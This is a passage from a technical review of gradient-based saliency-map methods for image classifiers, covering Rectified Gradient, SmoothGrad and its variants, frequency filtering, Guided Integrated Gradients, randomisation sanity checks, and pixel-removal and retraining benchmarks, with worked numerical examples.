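The omission might be acceptable to someone who only wants to see what supports the class, but because the rule applies at every layer, it can also remove evidence for the class. In the earlier function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the output at x = 0.5 is 0.5, and setting x to zero would reduce it to zero. The plain gradient is correctly positive, because raising x lowers the activation of a unit that counts against the class. That unit has activation 0.5 and R = −1, so the product is negative and all three methods block the gradient there. As a result,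 x gets a score of zero despite being responsible for the entire output. Kim and colleagues extend their argument to deep networks layer by layer, but they follow only the units kept at the previous step, so the argument doesn't cover features that affect the output through a unit already blocked.

### The threshold in Rectified Gradient

Kim and colleagues varied the percentile q on ImageNet pictures of cabbage butterflies. At q = 0 the maps were unreadable. The threshold τ is then the lowest product in the layer, which is usually negative, so even inactive units pass their gradient on. The maps improved sharply up to q = 20 and then hardly changed until q = 80. They suggest that this is because most ReLU activations are zero, which keeps τ near zero across this range and makes the method behave like Guided Backpropagation. Between 80 and 90, the maps highlighted the butterfly along with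 nearby flowers and grass. Above 95, they narrowed to the spots on its wings.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the flowers may help the network recognise a butterfly and that the spots may have influenced the network most. But whether the network used the flowers doesn't depend on q, and the method itself provides no basis for choosing between a map that shows the flowers and one that doesn't.

A simpler way to get a sparse map is to compute the ordinary gradient and set every value below some threshold to zero. This can't correct the order of the remaining pixels, because it doesn't change their values. Kim and colleagues used thresholding as a control, keeping only the top 5% of values in the maps of competing methods to make them about as sparse as Rectified Gradient maps with q = 98. They still found more background noise in the competing maps. This supports their view that noise builds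 up as the gradient passes back through the layers, which thresholding only the final map can't prevent.

Other tests used a small network trained on CIFAR-10. Rectified Gradient put the smallest total score on the background in 100 hand-outlined pictures, and its maps varied least between neighbouring pixels. These tests measure localisation and smoothness. In the experiment with random patches in the corner of every picture, one version of Rectified Gradient put the least score on the patch, with DeepLIFT close behind. A lower score on the patch isn't necessarily more accurate, because the experiment didn't measure how much the patch affects the output. The most relevant evidence for faithfulness is that Rectified Gradient also scored best when pixels were removed and the network was retrained.

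The version that did well on the patch also changes how gradients pass through max-pooling. In the earlier block of 5.0, 4.9, 4.8 and 1.0, ordinary backpropagation gives the whole gradient to the first position. The modified rule divides it in proportion to the activations, so the four positions get about 32%, 31%, 31% and 6%. The resulting map is smoother, but it is no longer the network's gradient.

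Nie, Zhang and Patel proved in 2018 that Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation partly reconstruct the picture regardless of the network's decision. Smilkov and colleagues had already noticed that Guided Backpropagation was the weakest of the methods they compared at separating two objects in the same picture, and Sarpong and Commey list it as failing randomisation tests. Kim and colleagues argue that the proof doesn't apply to their method, Rectified Gradient, because the products a·R don't follow a normal distribution and the threshold differs between layers. Rectified Gradient could still behave the same way for other reasons, especially at the middle percentiles, where it nearly coincides with Guided Backpropagation. Kim and colleagues also tested this more directly by altering pictures slightly to change the network's prediction. Many Rectified Gradient maps changed as well, and when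 they didn't, the other methods' maps hardly changed either.

### SmoothGrad and the function it describes

SmoothGrad leaves backpropagation alone and changes the input instead. It makes n copies of the picture, adds fresh random noise to each, computes the ordinary gradient for every copy and averages the results:

M(x) = (1/n) · Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ),

where each εₖ is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues recommended a σ of 10–20% of the range of pixel values and saw little further improvement beyond 50 copies. They chose these settings by eye and based their claim of clearer maps on looking through 200 pictures. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, still used 10% noise and 50 copies, and gave as their reason that it makes heatmaps "more visually appealing".

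The smoothed network introduced earlier gives this average an exact meaning. With E for the average over the noise, its output is

f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)].

For all but badly behaved functions, the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so

∇f_σ(x) = E[∇f(x + ε)].

SmoothGrad estimates the right-hand side, so its map is the gradient of f_σ, apart from sampling error. How well the map explains the original network f depends on how much f and f_σ differ.

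Sometimes the smoothed function is more informative. The earlier saturated example was

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁) + 0.01·x₂

at (2, 2), where the gradient is (0, 0.01) although x₁ accounts for nearly all of the output. With σ = 1, noise pushes x₁ below 1 in about 16% of copies, and in those copies its derivative is 1. SmoothGrad therefore gives (0.16, 0.01), which puts the features in the right order. With σ = 0.4, it happens in only 0.6% of copies, and the scores of (0.006, 0.01) are in the wrong order again.

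However, adding more noise can hide fine distinctions that a network relies on. For example, the output of f(x) = sin(10x) swings between −1 and 1 as its only input, x, changes. Noise with σ = 0.5 averages over so many of these swings that the smoothed function is almost flat, so SmoothGrad gives x a score near zero everywhere.

The order of averaging and taking absolute values also matters. Smilkov and colleagues average signed gradients and may take absolute values afterwards to draw the heatmap, which still shows the size of the smoothed network's gradient. Sarpong and Commey write the method with the absolute value inside the average, E[|∇f(x + ε)|], and point out that this version is not the gradient of any smoothed model. For f(x) = |x| at x = 0, half the noisy copies have slope 1 and half have slope −1. The signed average is 0, which is the correct slope for the smoothed function at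 its minimum, while the absolute average is 1.

With two inputs, the absolute version may not be the gradient of any function. If (g₁, g₂) is the gradient of a smooth function, the rate at which g₁ changes with x₂ must equal the rate at which g₂ changes with x₁. For f = x₁·x₂, the absolute version gives g₁ = E|x₂ + ε₂| and g₂ = E|x₁ + ε₁|. At (3, 1) with σ = 1, the two rates are about 0.68 and 0.997, so no function has (g₁, g₂) as its gradient. The map still measures how steeply the original network's output typically changes near the input.

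### Squared gradients and VarGrad

Two other methods use the same noisy copies. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradient of each feature, and VarGrad takes its variance. If g is the gradient for one feature across the copies, then

E[g²] = (E[g])² + Var(g),

so SmoothGrad-Squared equals the square of SmoothGrad plus VarGrad.

The squared version keeps gradients that would cancel out in a signed average, but it also loses the difference between evidence for and against a class. VarGrad has a more basic weakness. In the linear model f = 3x₁ + x₂, the gradients are 3 and 1 in every copy, so both variances are zero. VarGrad would produce a blank map however strongly the inputs affect the output. For small σ and a smooth function, the score of feature i is approximately

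σ² · Σⱼ (∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ)²,

which depends on curvature and not on slope. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* likewise concludes that VarGrad is independent of the gradient of the score.

Even so, VarGrad often does well in practice. In tests on the classifier ResNet50, Muzellec and colleagues rated each method by its score for restoring pixels minus its score for deleting them. VarGrad and the squared version both reached 0.36, compared with 0.23 for SmoothGrad and 0.18 for the plain gradient. In trained image classifiers, the pixels with unstable gradients may also tend to be the ones that matter, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

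### Choosing the amount of noise

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, explain why the choice of σ matters so much. As in the earlier sine example, taking a derivative magnifies each wave in the network's output in proportion to its frequency. Averaging over noise does the opposite and suppresses fast waves most. In SmoothGrad-Squared, the two effects together weight each frequency ω by

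ω² · exp(−8π²σ²ω²).

This weight peaks at ω ≈ 0.11/σ and is small at very low and very high frequencies. Doubling the noise therefore halves the frequency that the map mainly shows. Frequency here means how quickly the output changes with a pixel's value, not how quickly the map changes across the picture.

Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that SmoothGrad-Squared can reverse the ranking of two features when the noise level σ changes. In the saturated example, squaring the gradients lowers the σ at which the two features swap ranks from about 0.43 to 0.27. Someone who tries several values of σ and keeps the most convincing map may therefore also be choosing which feature ranks higher.

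They suggest choosing the σ that best matches the network's own frequencies, and they stress that "optimal" then refers to the amount of information extracted, whether or not a person would find it relevant. They also suggest SpectralLens, which averages the squared maps over all noise levels from 0 to 1. This avoids the arbitrary choice of one noise level, but averaging maps that differ doesn't show which of them is correct. When they deleted pixels from ImageNet pictures, SpectralLens scored worse than ordinary SmoothGrad-Squared (0.169 versus 0.157, where lower is better).

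In the study that introduced the explanation gap, Mehrpanah and colleagues also estimated how far cleaning moves a map from the plain gradient. They couldn't calculate the gap directly, so they used the change in the map's average spatial frequency. On a ReLU network trained on Imagenette, SmoothGrad lowered this frequency from 0.390 to 0.286 and Guided Backpropagation to 0.300. SmoothGrad changed it by only about 0.005 on the network with smoother units and by 0.001 on a vision transformer, apparently because there was much less roughness to remove.

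Guided Backpropagation did not change the frequency on the last two networks, probably because its rule applies to ReLU units and neither network has any, so it returned the plain gradient. The estimated gap can be zero even for a map that highlights the wrong part of the picture, because shifting a whole map sideways, with the edges wrapping around, leaves its average frequency unchanged.

Adding noise can also push pixel values outside their valid range. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a pixel at 0.05 falls below 0 in 31% of noisy copies when σ is 0.1. *AdaptGrad* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) traces some of the noise in SmoothGrad maps to these invalid values. It puts the share of samples outside the valid range at up to 12.62%, and adjusts the variance separately for each input dimension as a remedy. Text has a related problem. A word can't be changed slightly, so the noise has to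 be added to its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, and most noisy embeddings don't correspond to any word.

### Filtering high frequencies across the picture

FORGrad, a method by Muzellec and colleagues, mixes neighbouring pixels in the gradient map directly, which averaging over noisy inputs doesn't do. It splits the map into spatial frequencies, removes those above a cut-off and recombines the rest. A cut-off of 224 cycles per picture changes nothing. For the gradient multiplied by the input, 10 cycles worked best in their example, while 5 left the map too blurred to be useful.

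They chose the cut-off separately for each network and method by maximising the restoring-minus-deleting score on 1,280 ImageNet pictures, then tested it on 1,280 others. The score rose from 0.18 to 0.28 for the plain gradient and from 0.23 to 0.37 for SmoothGrad, but fell from 0.36 to 0.35 for VarGrad. The improvement was smaller on a vision transformer, which fits their explanation that max-pooling causes much of the roughness in convolutional networks.

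Using new pictures rules out a cut-off that only suits the pictures used to choose it, but the score itself may still favour smooth maps. Deleting pixels in the order given by a smooth map removes neighbouring pixels together, which may wipe out a whole eye or wheel, while following a speckled map leaves every part of the object partly visible. Filtering barely changed another measure, which replaces random sets of pixels and checks whether the output falls most for the sets with the highest scores. For the plain gradient, it went from 0.40 to 0.39. Muzellec and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the measure, because even random maps score better on it when they contain more high frequencies. If so, an opposite bias in the first score could explain part of FORGrad's gain.

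Blurring the finished map is simpler still. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) reports that blurring integrated gradients improved localisation in grids of several pictures more than SmoothGrad did, with much less computation. But some of the attribution spread into neighbouring pictures in the grid, which lowered the result on another test. Any spatial filter carries this risk, since a pixel can score highly because of the pixels around it.

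Multiplying a saliency map by the input image makes the map look sharper. Smilkov and colleagues note that some of this sharpness may come from edges in the image itself. Pixels with value 0 also disappear from the map, so if black is 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that the multiplication made integrated gradients maps look better but score worse in pixel-removal tests.

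### A different path for integrated gradients

Integrated gradients has its own source of noise, because it collects gradients at many points along a straight path from the baseline to the picture. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) found that these gradients were about ten times as large as the slope of the output in the direction of the path. Most of that gradient concerns changes that the path doesn't make. Gradients at different points on the path tend to be similar, so these contributions add up on irrelevant pixels instead of canceling out.

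Their method chooses a path that avoids large gradients:

1. Start at the baseline, such as a black picture, and compute the gradient.
2. Among the pixels that haven't yet reached their final value, pick the 10% with the smallest absolute gradients.
3. Move only these pixels towards their final values, and add each pixel's gradient times the distance it moved to its score.
4. Recompute the gradient and repeat until every pixel matches the original picture.

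The scores still add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the picture and the baseline, as Sarpong and Commey confirm for any path of this kind, but the path affects how that total is divided among the pixels. Kapishnikov and colleagues report that their method outperformed related ones in nearly every experiment. However, the low scores in the background come partly from the method's design, because it changes each pixel when that pixel's gradient is among the smallest, which tends to keep the pixel's score low.

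The order in which the features move can also change the scores greatly. Take f = x₁·x₂ with the input (3, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0.1). The gradient at the baseline is (0.1, 0), so x₂ moves first because its gradient is smaller. That gradient stays zero while x₁ is zero, so x₂ gets a score of 0 and x₁ then gets the full score of 3. With a baseline of (0.1, 0), x₁ moves first and the scores change from (3, 0) to (0, 3). On the straight path, the same small change in the baseline only moves the scores from (1.65, 1.35) to (1.45, 1.55).

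As a compromise, Kapishnikov and colleagues propose making the path return to the straight line at fixed points, called anchors. More anchors bring the scores closer to those of ordinary integrated gradients, but also make the path more likely to cross a region of large gradients.

### Faster smoothing and transformers

SmoothGrad needs a separate backward pass for every noisy copy of the image, so people tend to use few copies and accept some sampling error. In *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations*, Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025) split the expected gradient into parts across the network and target only the nonlinear steps that cause shattering, which avoids sampling whole images. They report a more than 100-fold speedup.

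Smoothing replaces a ReLU unit's on-off slope with its average slope under noise. For example, a unit with an input of 0.1 has a slope of 1. If noise gives that input a standard deviation of 0.2, the unit is active 69% of the time, so its expected slope is 0.69. Multiplying these averages across layers gives the average of the product only if the slopes are uncorrelated, and they may be correlated because the same noise affects every layer. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) also uses a formula instead of repeated sampling to soften the on-off decisions inside convolutional networks and transformers.

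Vision transformers need a different treatment because much of their roughness has other causes. They cut a picture into patches, and their attention layers mix information between the patches using weights that themselves depend on the picture. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, write each layer as F(X) = L(X)·X + B, where L(X) is the mixing for this particular input and B is a constant. By the product rule, the derivative has two parts:

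L(X) + (derivative of L at X)·X.

The first part describes how the layer mixes its current input, and the second describes how the mixing would change if the input changed. Wróbel and colleagues discard the second part because it can magnify small, unstable variations. To suppress the grid pattern left by the patches, they then compute maps for many slightly shifted or rotated copies of the picture, move each map back into place and average them. Finally, they average over random noise, as in SmoothGrad, and multiply by the picture. They report maps that are more stable and spatially precise than those from existing methods.

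Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge that the parts they suppress, including the grid pattern, contribute to the network's behaviour, but they argue that patterns which stay much the same for every picture don't help to explain a particular prediction.

Ignoring how the mixing changes with the input is a more serious loss. Suppose one patch supplies a value x₁ and another supplies only its weight x₂, so that f = x₁·x₂. At (3, 1), holding the mixing fixed gives the coefficients (1, 0), and multiplying these by the input gives the scores (3, 0). Averaging over random noise leaves the second score at zero, even though setting x₂ to zero would reduce the output from 3 to 0. The plain gradient, (1, 3), gives at least some indication of this effect because its second entry is nonzero.

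## Tests that randomise the network

Every method that cleans a saliency map by discarding part of the gradient risks discarding so much that the map no longer depends on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for this failure. They noted that edge detectors, which mark sharp changes in an image's brightness without using a network, produce output that looks strikingly like some popular saliency maps.

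### Random weights and random labels

The first test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones. In the cascading version, Adebayo and colleagues started at the output layer and randomised successive layers until no learned weights remained, which took 17 steps for the ImageNet classifier Inception v3. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact.

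The second test trains a new network on shuffled labels until it gets more than 95% of them right. The network can only memorise these labels, so its accuracy on new pictures is no better than chance. If its maps match those of a network trained on the true labels, the saliency method can't be explaining how pictures relate to labels.

The tests compared maps by the rank order of their pixel values, with and without signs, and by the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch. They also compared the directions of edges.

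The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map. SmoothGrad maps changed substantially when the labels were random.

With integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input, the outline of a bird stayed visible even with several blocks of Inception v3 randomised. The rank correlation of absolute scores stayed high, but the correlation of signed scores dropped to about zero almost at once. Both methods multiply by the input, which keeps the picture's outline in the map whatever the gradient is. Someone looking only at the heatmap could therefore mistake a map from a network trained on random labels for a real explanation.

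### Why Guided Backpropagation redraws the picture

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explained why Guided Backpropagation depends so little on the class. They began with a network with one convolutional layer of random filters, followed by ReLU units and a random weighted sum for each class. Each filter w acts on a small patch y of the image.

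1. A unit is active only if ⟨w, y⟩ is positive, so every active filter points within 90 degrees of the patch.
2. Averaged over many active filters, the sideways components cancel and the direction of the patch remains. For normally distributed filters with standard deviation c, the average of w, counting inactive filters as zero, is (c/√(2π)) · y/‖y‖.
3. Ordinary backpropagation multiplies each filter by its output weight. These weights are positive as often as negative, so the filters cancel and the map is noise.
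4. Guided Backpropagation drops the negative weights. The remaining filters add up to the direction of the patch.
5. Putting all the patches back in place gives roughly the original picture, whichever class the map is supposed to explain.

Deconvolution also passes gradients through inactive units, so step 1 fails and the deconvolution map of this network is noise. Adding max-pooling mostly restores the picture, because pooling tends to send the gradient to active units.

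The effect also depends on the filters being small. When Nie and colleagues used a fully connected network instead, even 70,000 hidden units gave a worse reconstruction than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

Trained filters reconstruct only part of the picture. Many respond to edges, for example, so patches without edges drop out. This makes the maps look clean, but which parts remain depends little on the class. In the classifier VGG-16, Guided Backpropagation gave nearly the same map whether the dense layers at the top were trained or random. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a lot, while the Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution maps hardly changed.

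### Does Rectified Gradient escape?

Kim and colleagues exempt Rectified Gradient from this analysis because of the distribution of its products a·R and its varying threshold. But the reconstruction in Nie and colleagues' simple network doesn't require a normal distribution or a fixed threshold. If the threshold is zero or higher, every gradient that passes is positive. Whether it passes depends on the filter only through a, which measures how well the filter matches the patch. The filters' components perpendicular to the patch therefore still cancel, and the patch remains. A high threshold keeps fewer units, which makes the averaging rougher and removes weakly matched patches, but it doesn't add information about the class.

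This argument applies only to a network with one random layer, so evidence from trained networks matters more. In the test with altered pictures, Kim and colleagues used Inception v4 and a standard attack that shifts each pixel by a small fixed amount. They reported that only the Rectified Gradient maps fitted the new class labels and concluded that the method was at least as sensitive to class as the others. For pictures where no method's map changed much, they suggested that the attack may barely have changed which units were active.

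That possibility also makes the successful cases weaker evidence. An attack changes activations throughout the network, and Rectified Gradient uses activations to select which gradients pass, so its map could change even if the method were insensitive to the class. A more direct test is to compare maps of two classes for the same unaltered picture, since all the activations then stay the same.

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) ran this test on 200 pictures, along with the cascading weight test. They used VGG-16, ResNet50 and a small network trained on CIFAR-10. For Rectified Gradient, they followed Kim and colleagues' recommendation of q = 98.

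Rectified Gradient failed, as did Guided Backpropagation, Deconvolution and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation. Their maps for the correct class and a random class were almost identical, with an SSIM close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods. The only modified backpropagation rule to pass was DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input.

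Sixt and colleagues also found a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code that had kept the Guided Backpropagation maps identical even when the early layers were random. With the bug fixed, the maps still did not depend on the later layers, which produce the network's final output.

### How a product of matrices loses the class

Sixt and colleagues' main explanation concerns the z⁺-rule, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation that counts only positive contributions. Each unit divides its relevance among the units in the layer below in proportion to how much each one raised its value. A matrix with no negative entries describes this division for one layer, and multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives the map.

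Suppose each layer has two units and uses the matrix

A = [0.7 0.4; 0.3 0.6],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The first unit passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second unit passes on 40% and 60%. To explain "cat", put all the relevance on the first unit at the top, and to explain "dog", put it all on the second. The two maps are then the columns of the matrix product:

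| Layers passed | Map for "cat" | Map for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.400, 0.600) |
| 2 | (0.610, 0.390) | (0.520, 0.480) |
| 4 | (0.575, 0.425) | (0.567, 0.433) |

The maps differ in which unit they rank higher after one layer, but they are nearly the same after four. Each layer mixes the two columns using only positive weights, so the new columns always lie between the old ones.

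When the columns all point in the same direction, the matrix has rank one and equals c·γᵀ for two vectors c and γ. Multiplying it by any starting vector v gives c·(γᵀv), a multiple of c. The class can then change only the map's scale and sign, and rescaling for display hides the scale.

Sixt and colleagues proved that an infinite product of non-negative matrices approaches rank one if the matrices converge to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Two columns are orthogonal if the units they represent share no units in the layer below. Distant positions in a picture may not share inputs, which is one reason convolutional layers converge more slowly. In a simulation with layer sizes like those of VGG-16, the product of random non-negative matrices converged to a single direction, within rounding error, after seven multiplications.

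Negative entries can preserve the difference. With B = [1 −1; 1 1] in every layer, four layers turn "cat" into (−4, 0) and "dog" into (0, −4), which are still at right angles. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, and when Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, it converged too. They also noticed that the relevance rules with enough negative weight to avoid convergence produced noisy maps, so in those cases the cleaner map had lost information about the class.

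The theorem doesn't cover Rectified Gradient, Guided Backpropagation or Deconvolution, because these methods multiply by weights of both signs and then discard part of the result. Sixt and colleagues call this a different failure and refer to Nie and colleagues' analysis.

A rough calculation shows that setting negative values to zero can still make maps more similar. Two long random vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0. Setting their negative entries to zero raises it to 1/π, or about 0.32. Multiplying both vectors by the same large random matrix hardly changes their similarity, but setting the negative entries to zero again after each multiplication raises it to 0.49, 0.60 and then 0.68. Sixt and colleagues measured the same effect by sending pairs of random vectors back through real networks. With most of the modified rules, the similarity reached at least 0.99.

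### Objections to the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result depends on the task. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a random network may also respond mostly to the digit. The maps for the trained and random networks would then look alike, and the method would fail the test even though both maps were correct.

They designed tasks in which the correct maps should differ. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each MNIST picture, then trained one network to identify the added shape, if any, and another to identify the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy. In another, they paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. In the examples they show, both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and the maps clearly differed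 from those of a random network.

These results show that Guided Backpropagation depends on training, but they don't contradict Sixt and colleagues. If the convolutional layers have learned to filter out baboons, a method that redraws whatever those layers let through will show only the espresso, even if it ignores the final layers. Yona and Greenfeld conclude instead that the test may be too weak to separate one method from another.

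*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber et al., 2022) shows that the similarity measures favour noisy maps. SSIM includes the covariance between corresponding patches of two maps, which is zero for independent noise. A method that produced random noise regardless of the network would therefore get an almost perfect score.

The same problem affects real maps that contain some noise. Suppose two maps share a pattern with variance 1, and each also contains independent noise with variance v. Their correlation is 1/(1 + v), so noise with v = 3 reduces it from 1 to 0.25 even though the shared pattern is unchanged. Removing noise from a map can therefore worsen its score without making the map less dependent on the network.

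Binder and colleagues also object that the layers left unrandomised still affect which pixels matter. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, randomising the layers above them can't make the output respond to it, so an accurate map should leave that pixel dark both before and after. Units with strong activations also tend to remain influential after the weights above them are randomised. Suppose two equally large groups of units are given random weights, and one group's activations are three times as strong as the other's. When the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the weaker group's exceeds it only about 10% of the time.

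In residual networks, shortcuts carry information around a randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should hardly have changed. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation changes the map, not to rank methods that pass.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Their Smooth version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing maps, and randomises the network from the bottom up. This made the plain gradient and SmoothGrad look less sensitive to the weights, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument, and barely affected Guided Backpropagation. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from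 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removes explains only a small part of the gap.

Their Efficient version measures how much the entropy of a map's scores rises when the whole network is randomised, rather than comparing maps pixel by pixel. It computes the entropy from a histogram of the scores. No method performed best on every task. The histogram doesn't record position, so if randomising the network only moved the high scores from a cat to a sofa, the entropy would stay the same.

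Recent results still depend on the measure used to compare maps. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), randomising the last three layers of VGG-16 left the pixel ranking of one method's maps almost unchanged, with a correlation near 1.00, while SSIM fell to around 0.5. Conversely, in *qZACH-ViT* (2026), cosine similarity stayed at 0.963 after full randomisation, although the top 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, about the level expected by chance. Smooth maps with no negative values can have a high cosine similarity even when they highlight different places.

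### What a result can establish

These objections cast more doubt on how the tests rank methods than on the failures the tests found. Noise lowers similarity, so it can't explain why two maps are nearly identical. Lower layers that were not randomised can explain some of the similarity after randomisation, but Sixt and colleagues also found nearly identical maps for different classes in fully trained networks. If a pixel supports "cat" and counts against "dog", a signed map that is the same for both classes must be wrong about at least one of them.

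For Rectified Gradient, this evidence outweighs the results from the altered pictures, at least at the setting that Sixt and colleagues tested. A map that ignores the class may still help locate the object in a photograph that contains only one, but it can't explain why the network chose one class over another.

Passing these tests establishes much less than failing them. A program that seeded a random number generator with the network's weights and plotted the output as a heatmap would pass both. Even the plain gradient can pass and be wrong. In the earlier saturated example with two features, new random weights would almost certainly change the gradient, but the original gradient still ranks the features in the wrong order.

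## Tests that remove the highlighted features

Removal tests check a map's ranking directly by removing the top-ranked features and recording how the network's output changes. Much of the evidence that cleaned maps are more faithful comes from these tests, which are still in routine use. For example, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) used them in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* to check the Grad-CAM maps of a network that recognises hand signs. However, removing a pixel means replacing it with another value, and the choice of value can determine which method scores best.

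### Deletion and insertion curves

Take a picture with four patches, A to D, and a classifier whose confidence in the right class is 0.9. Blanking out patch A lowers the confidence by 0.5, B by 0.2 and C by 0.1, while D makes no difference. One map ranks the patches A, B, C, D, and another ranks them in reverse. Deleting the patches in each order gives these confidences:

| Patches deleted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
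|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order A, B, C, D | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Order D, C, B, A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.70 |

The last column is the area under the curve when straight lines join the points and each step covers a quarter of the picture. For the first row it is ¼ · (0.9/2 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1/2) = 0.30. A smaller area is better because it means that the confidence fell sooner. An insertion curve starts from the blank picture and restores the patches in the map's order. With the order A, B, C, D, the confidence goes 0.1, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, which gives an area of 0.70. For insertion, a larger area is better.

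Gomez and Mouchère (2023) point out in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* that both areas depend only on the order of the scores. Increasing a map's contrast therefore changes neither area. Setting small values to zero does change them, but arbitrarily. If a cleaned map keeps scores for only 5% of the pixels, the other 95% are tied, and most of the curve depends on how the software breaks ties.

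Gomez and Mouchère worry more about how much the results vary between pictures, since the ranking of methods often changes from one picture to the next. They measure the agreement between these rankings with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means that every picture ranks the methods identically, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. They suspect that networks behave erratically on masked pictures because the training data included none. Adding masked pictures to the training data raised the agreement, though by an amount that varied with the dataset and the test.

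### Removing pixels and retraining the network

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how serious this unfamiliarity can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour, the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the pictures was still there, so the first network's accuracy fell mainly because it had not been trained on pictures like these.

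Their remedy is remove and retrain, or ROAR:

1. Train a network and compute a map for every training and test picture.
2. In each picture, replace the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures and measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures.

The lower the new accuracy, the better the map. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on ImageNet, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds), and trained five networks for every setting. They included two controls that do not use the network: a random ranking and a Sobel filter, which detects edges.

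They justified the retraining with artificial data. Each example has 16 features,

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10,

and the label is whether z is positive. Only the first four entries of a are non-zero, so only four features contain any trace of z. The noise η appears in all 16 features, in proportions given by d, and ε is extra noise. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and deleted features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it held steady until the informative features began to go.

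They concluded that the test without retraining was wrong. But the 12 features are suppressor variables. The best linear model generally gives them weight because they help it subtract η from the four features that contain z. The original model's accuracy fell because it did rely on them. A retrained model doesn't need them because it can cancel η using only the remaining four. ROAR thus measures whether the removed features held information about the label that the rest of the picture cannot replace, whereas faithfulness concerns whether the original network used those features.

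### SmoothGrad, its squared form and VarGrad

Hooker and colleagues also ran the opposite test, keeping only the top-ranked pixels and retraining. A good map should then give high accuracy. The table shows accuracy in percent for both tests. On unaltered pictures, accuracy was 66.65% for Birdsnap and 84.54% for Food-101.

| Ranking | Birdsnap, top 90% removed | Birdsnap, only top 10% kept | Food-101, top 90% removed | Food-101, only top 10% kept |
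|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.12 | 37.24 | 68.37 | 68.13 |
| Sobel filter | 44.33 | 44.81 | 69.58 | 69.08 |
| Plain gradient | 56.08 | 57.51 | 78.36 | 78.82 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.02 | 64.64 | 83.14 | 83.30 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 12.40 | 55.32 | 8.34 | 73.05 |
| VarGrad | 9.23 | 55.03 | 15.69 | 74.24 |

The study became famous for its removal results. Removing the pixels that the plain gradient ranked highest did less damage than removing pixels at random. Removing SmoothGrad's top-ranked pixels did even less damage, although SmoothGrad averages 15 maps. The rankings from squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad led to far more damage than any others. Results on ImageNet were similar, with accuracy after removal at 63.53% for the random ranking, 66.75% for the plain gradient, 11.09% for squared SmoothGrad and 10.41% for VarGrad.

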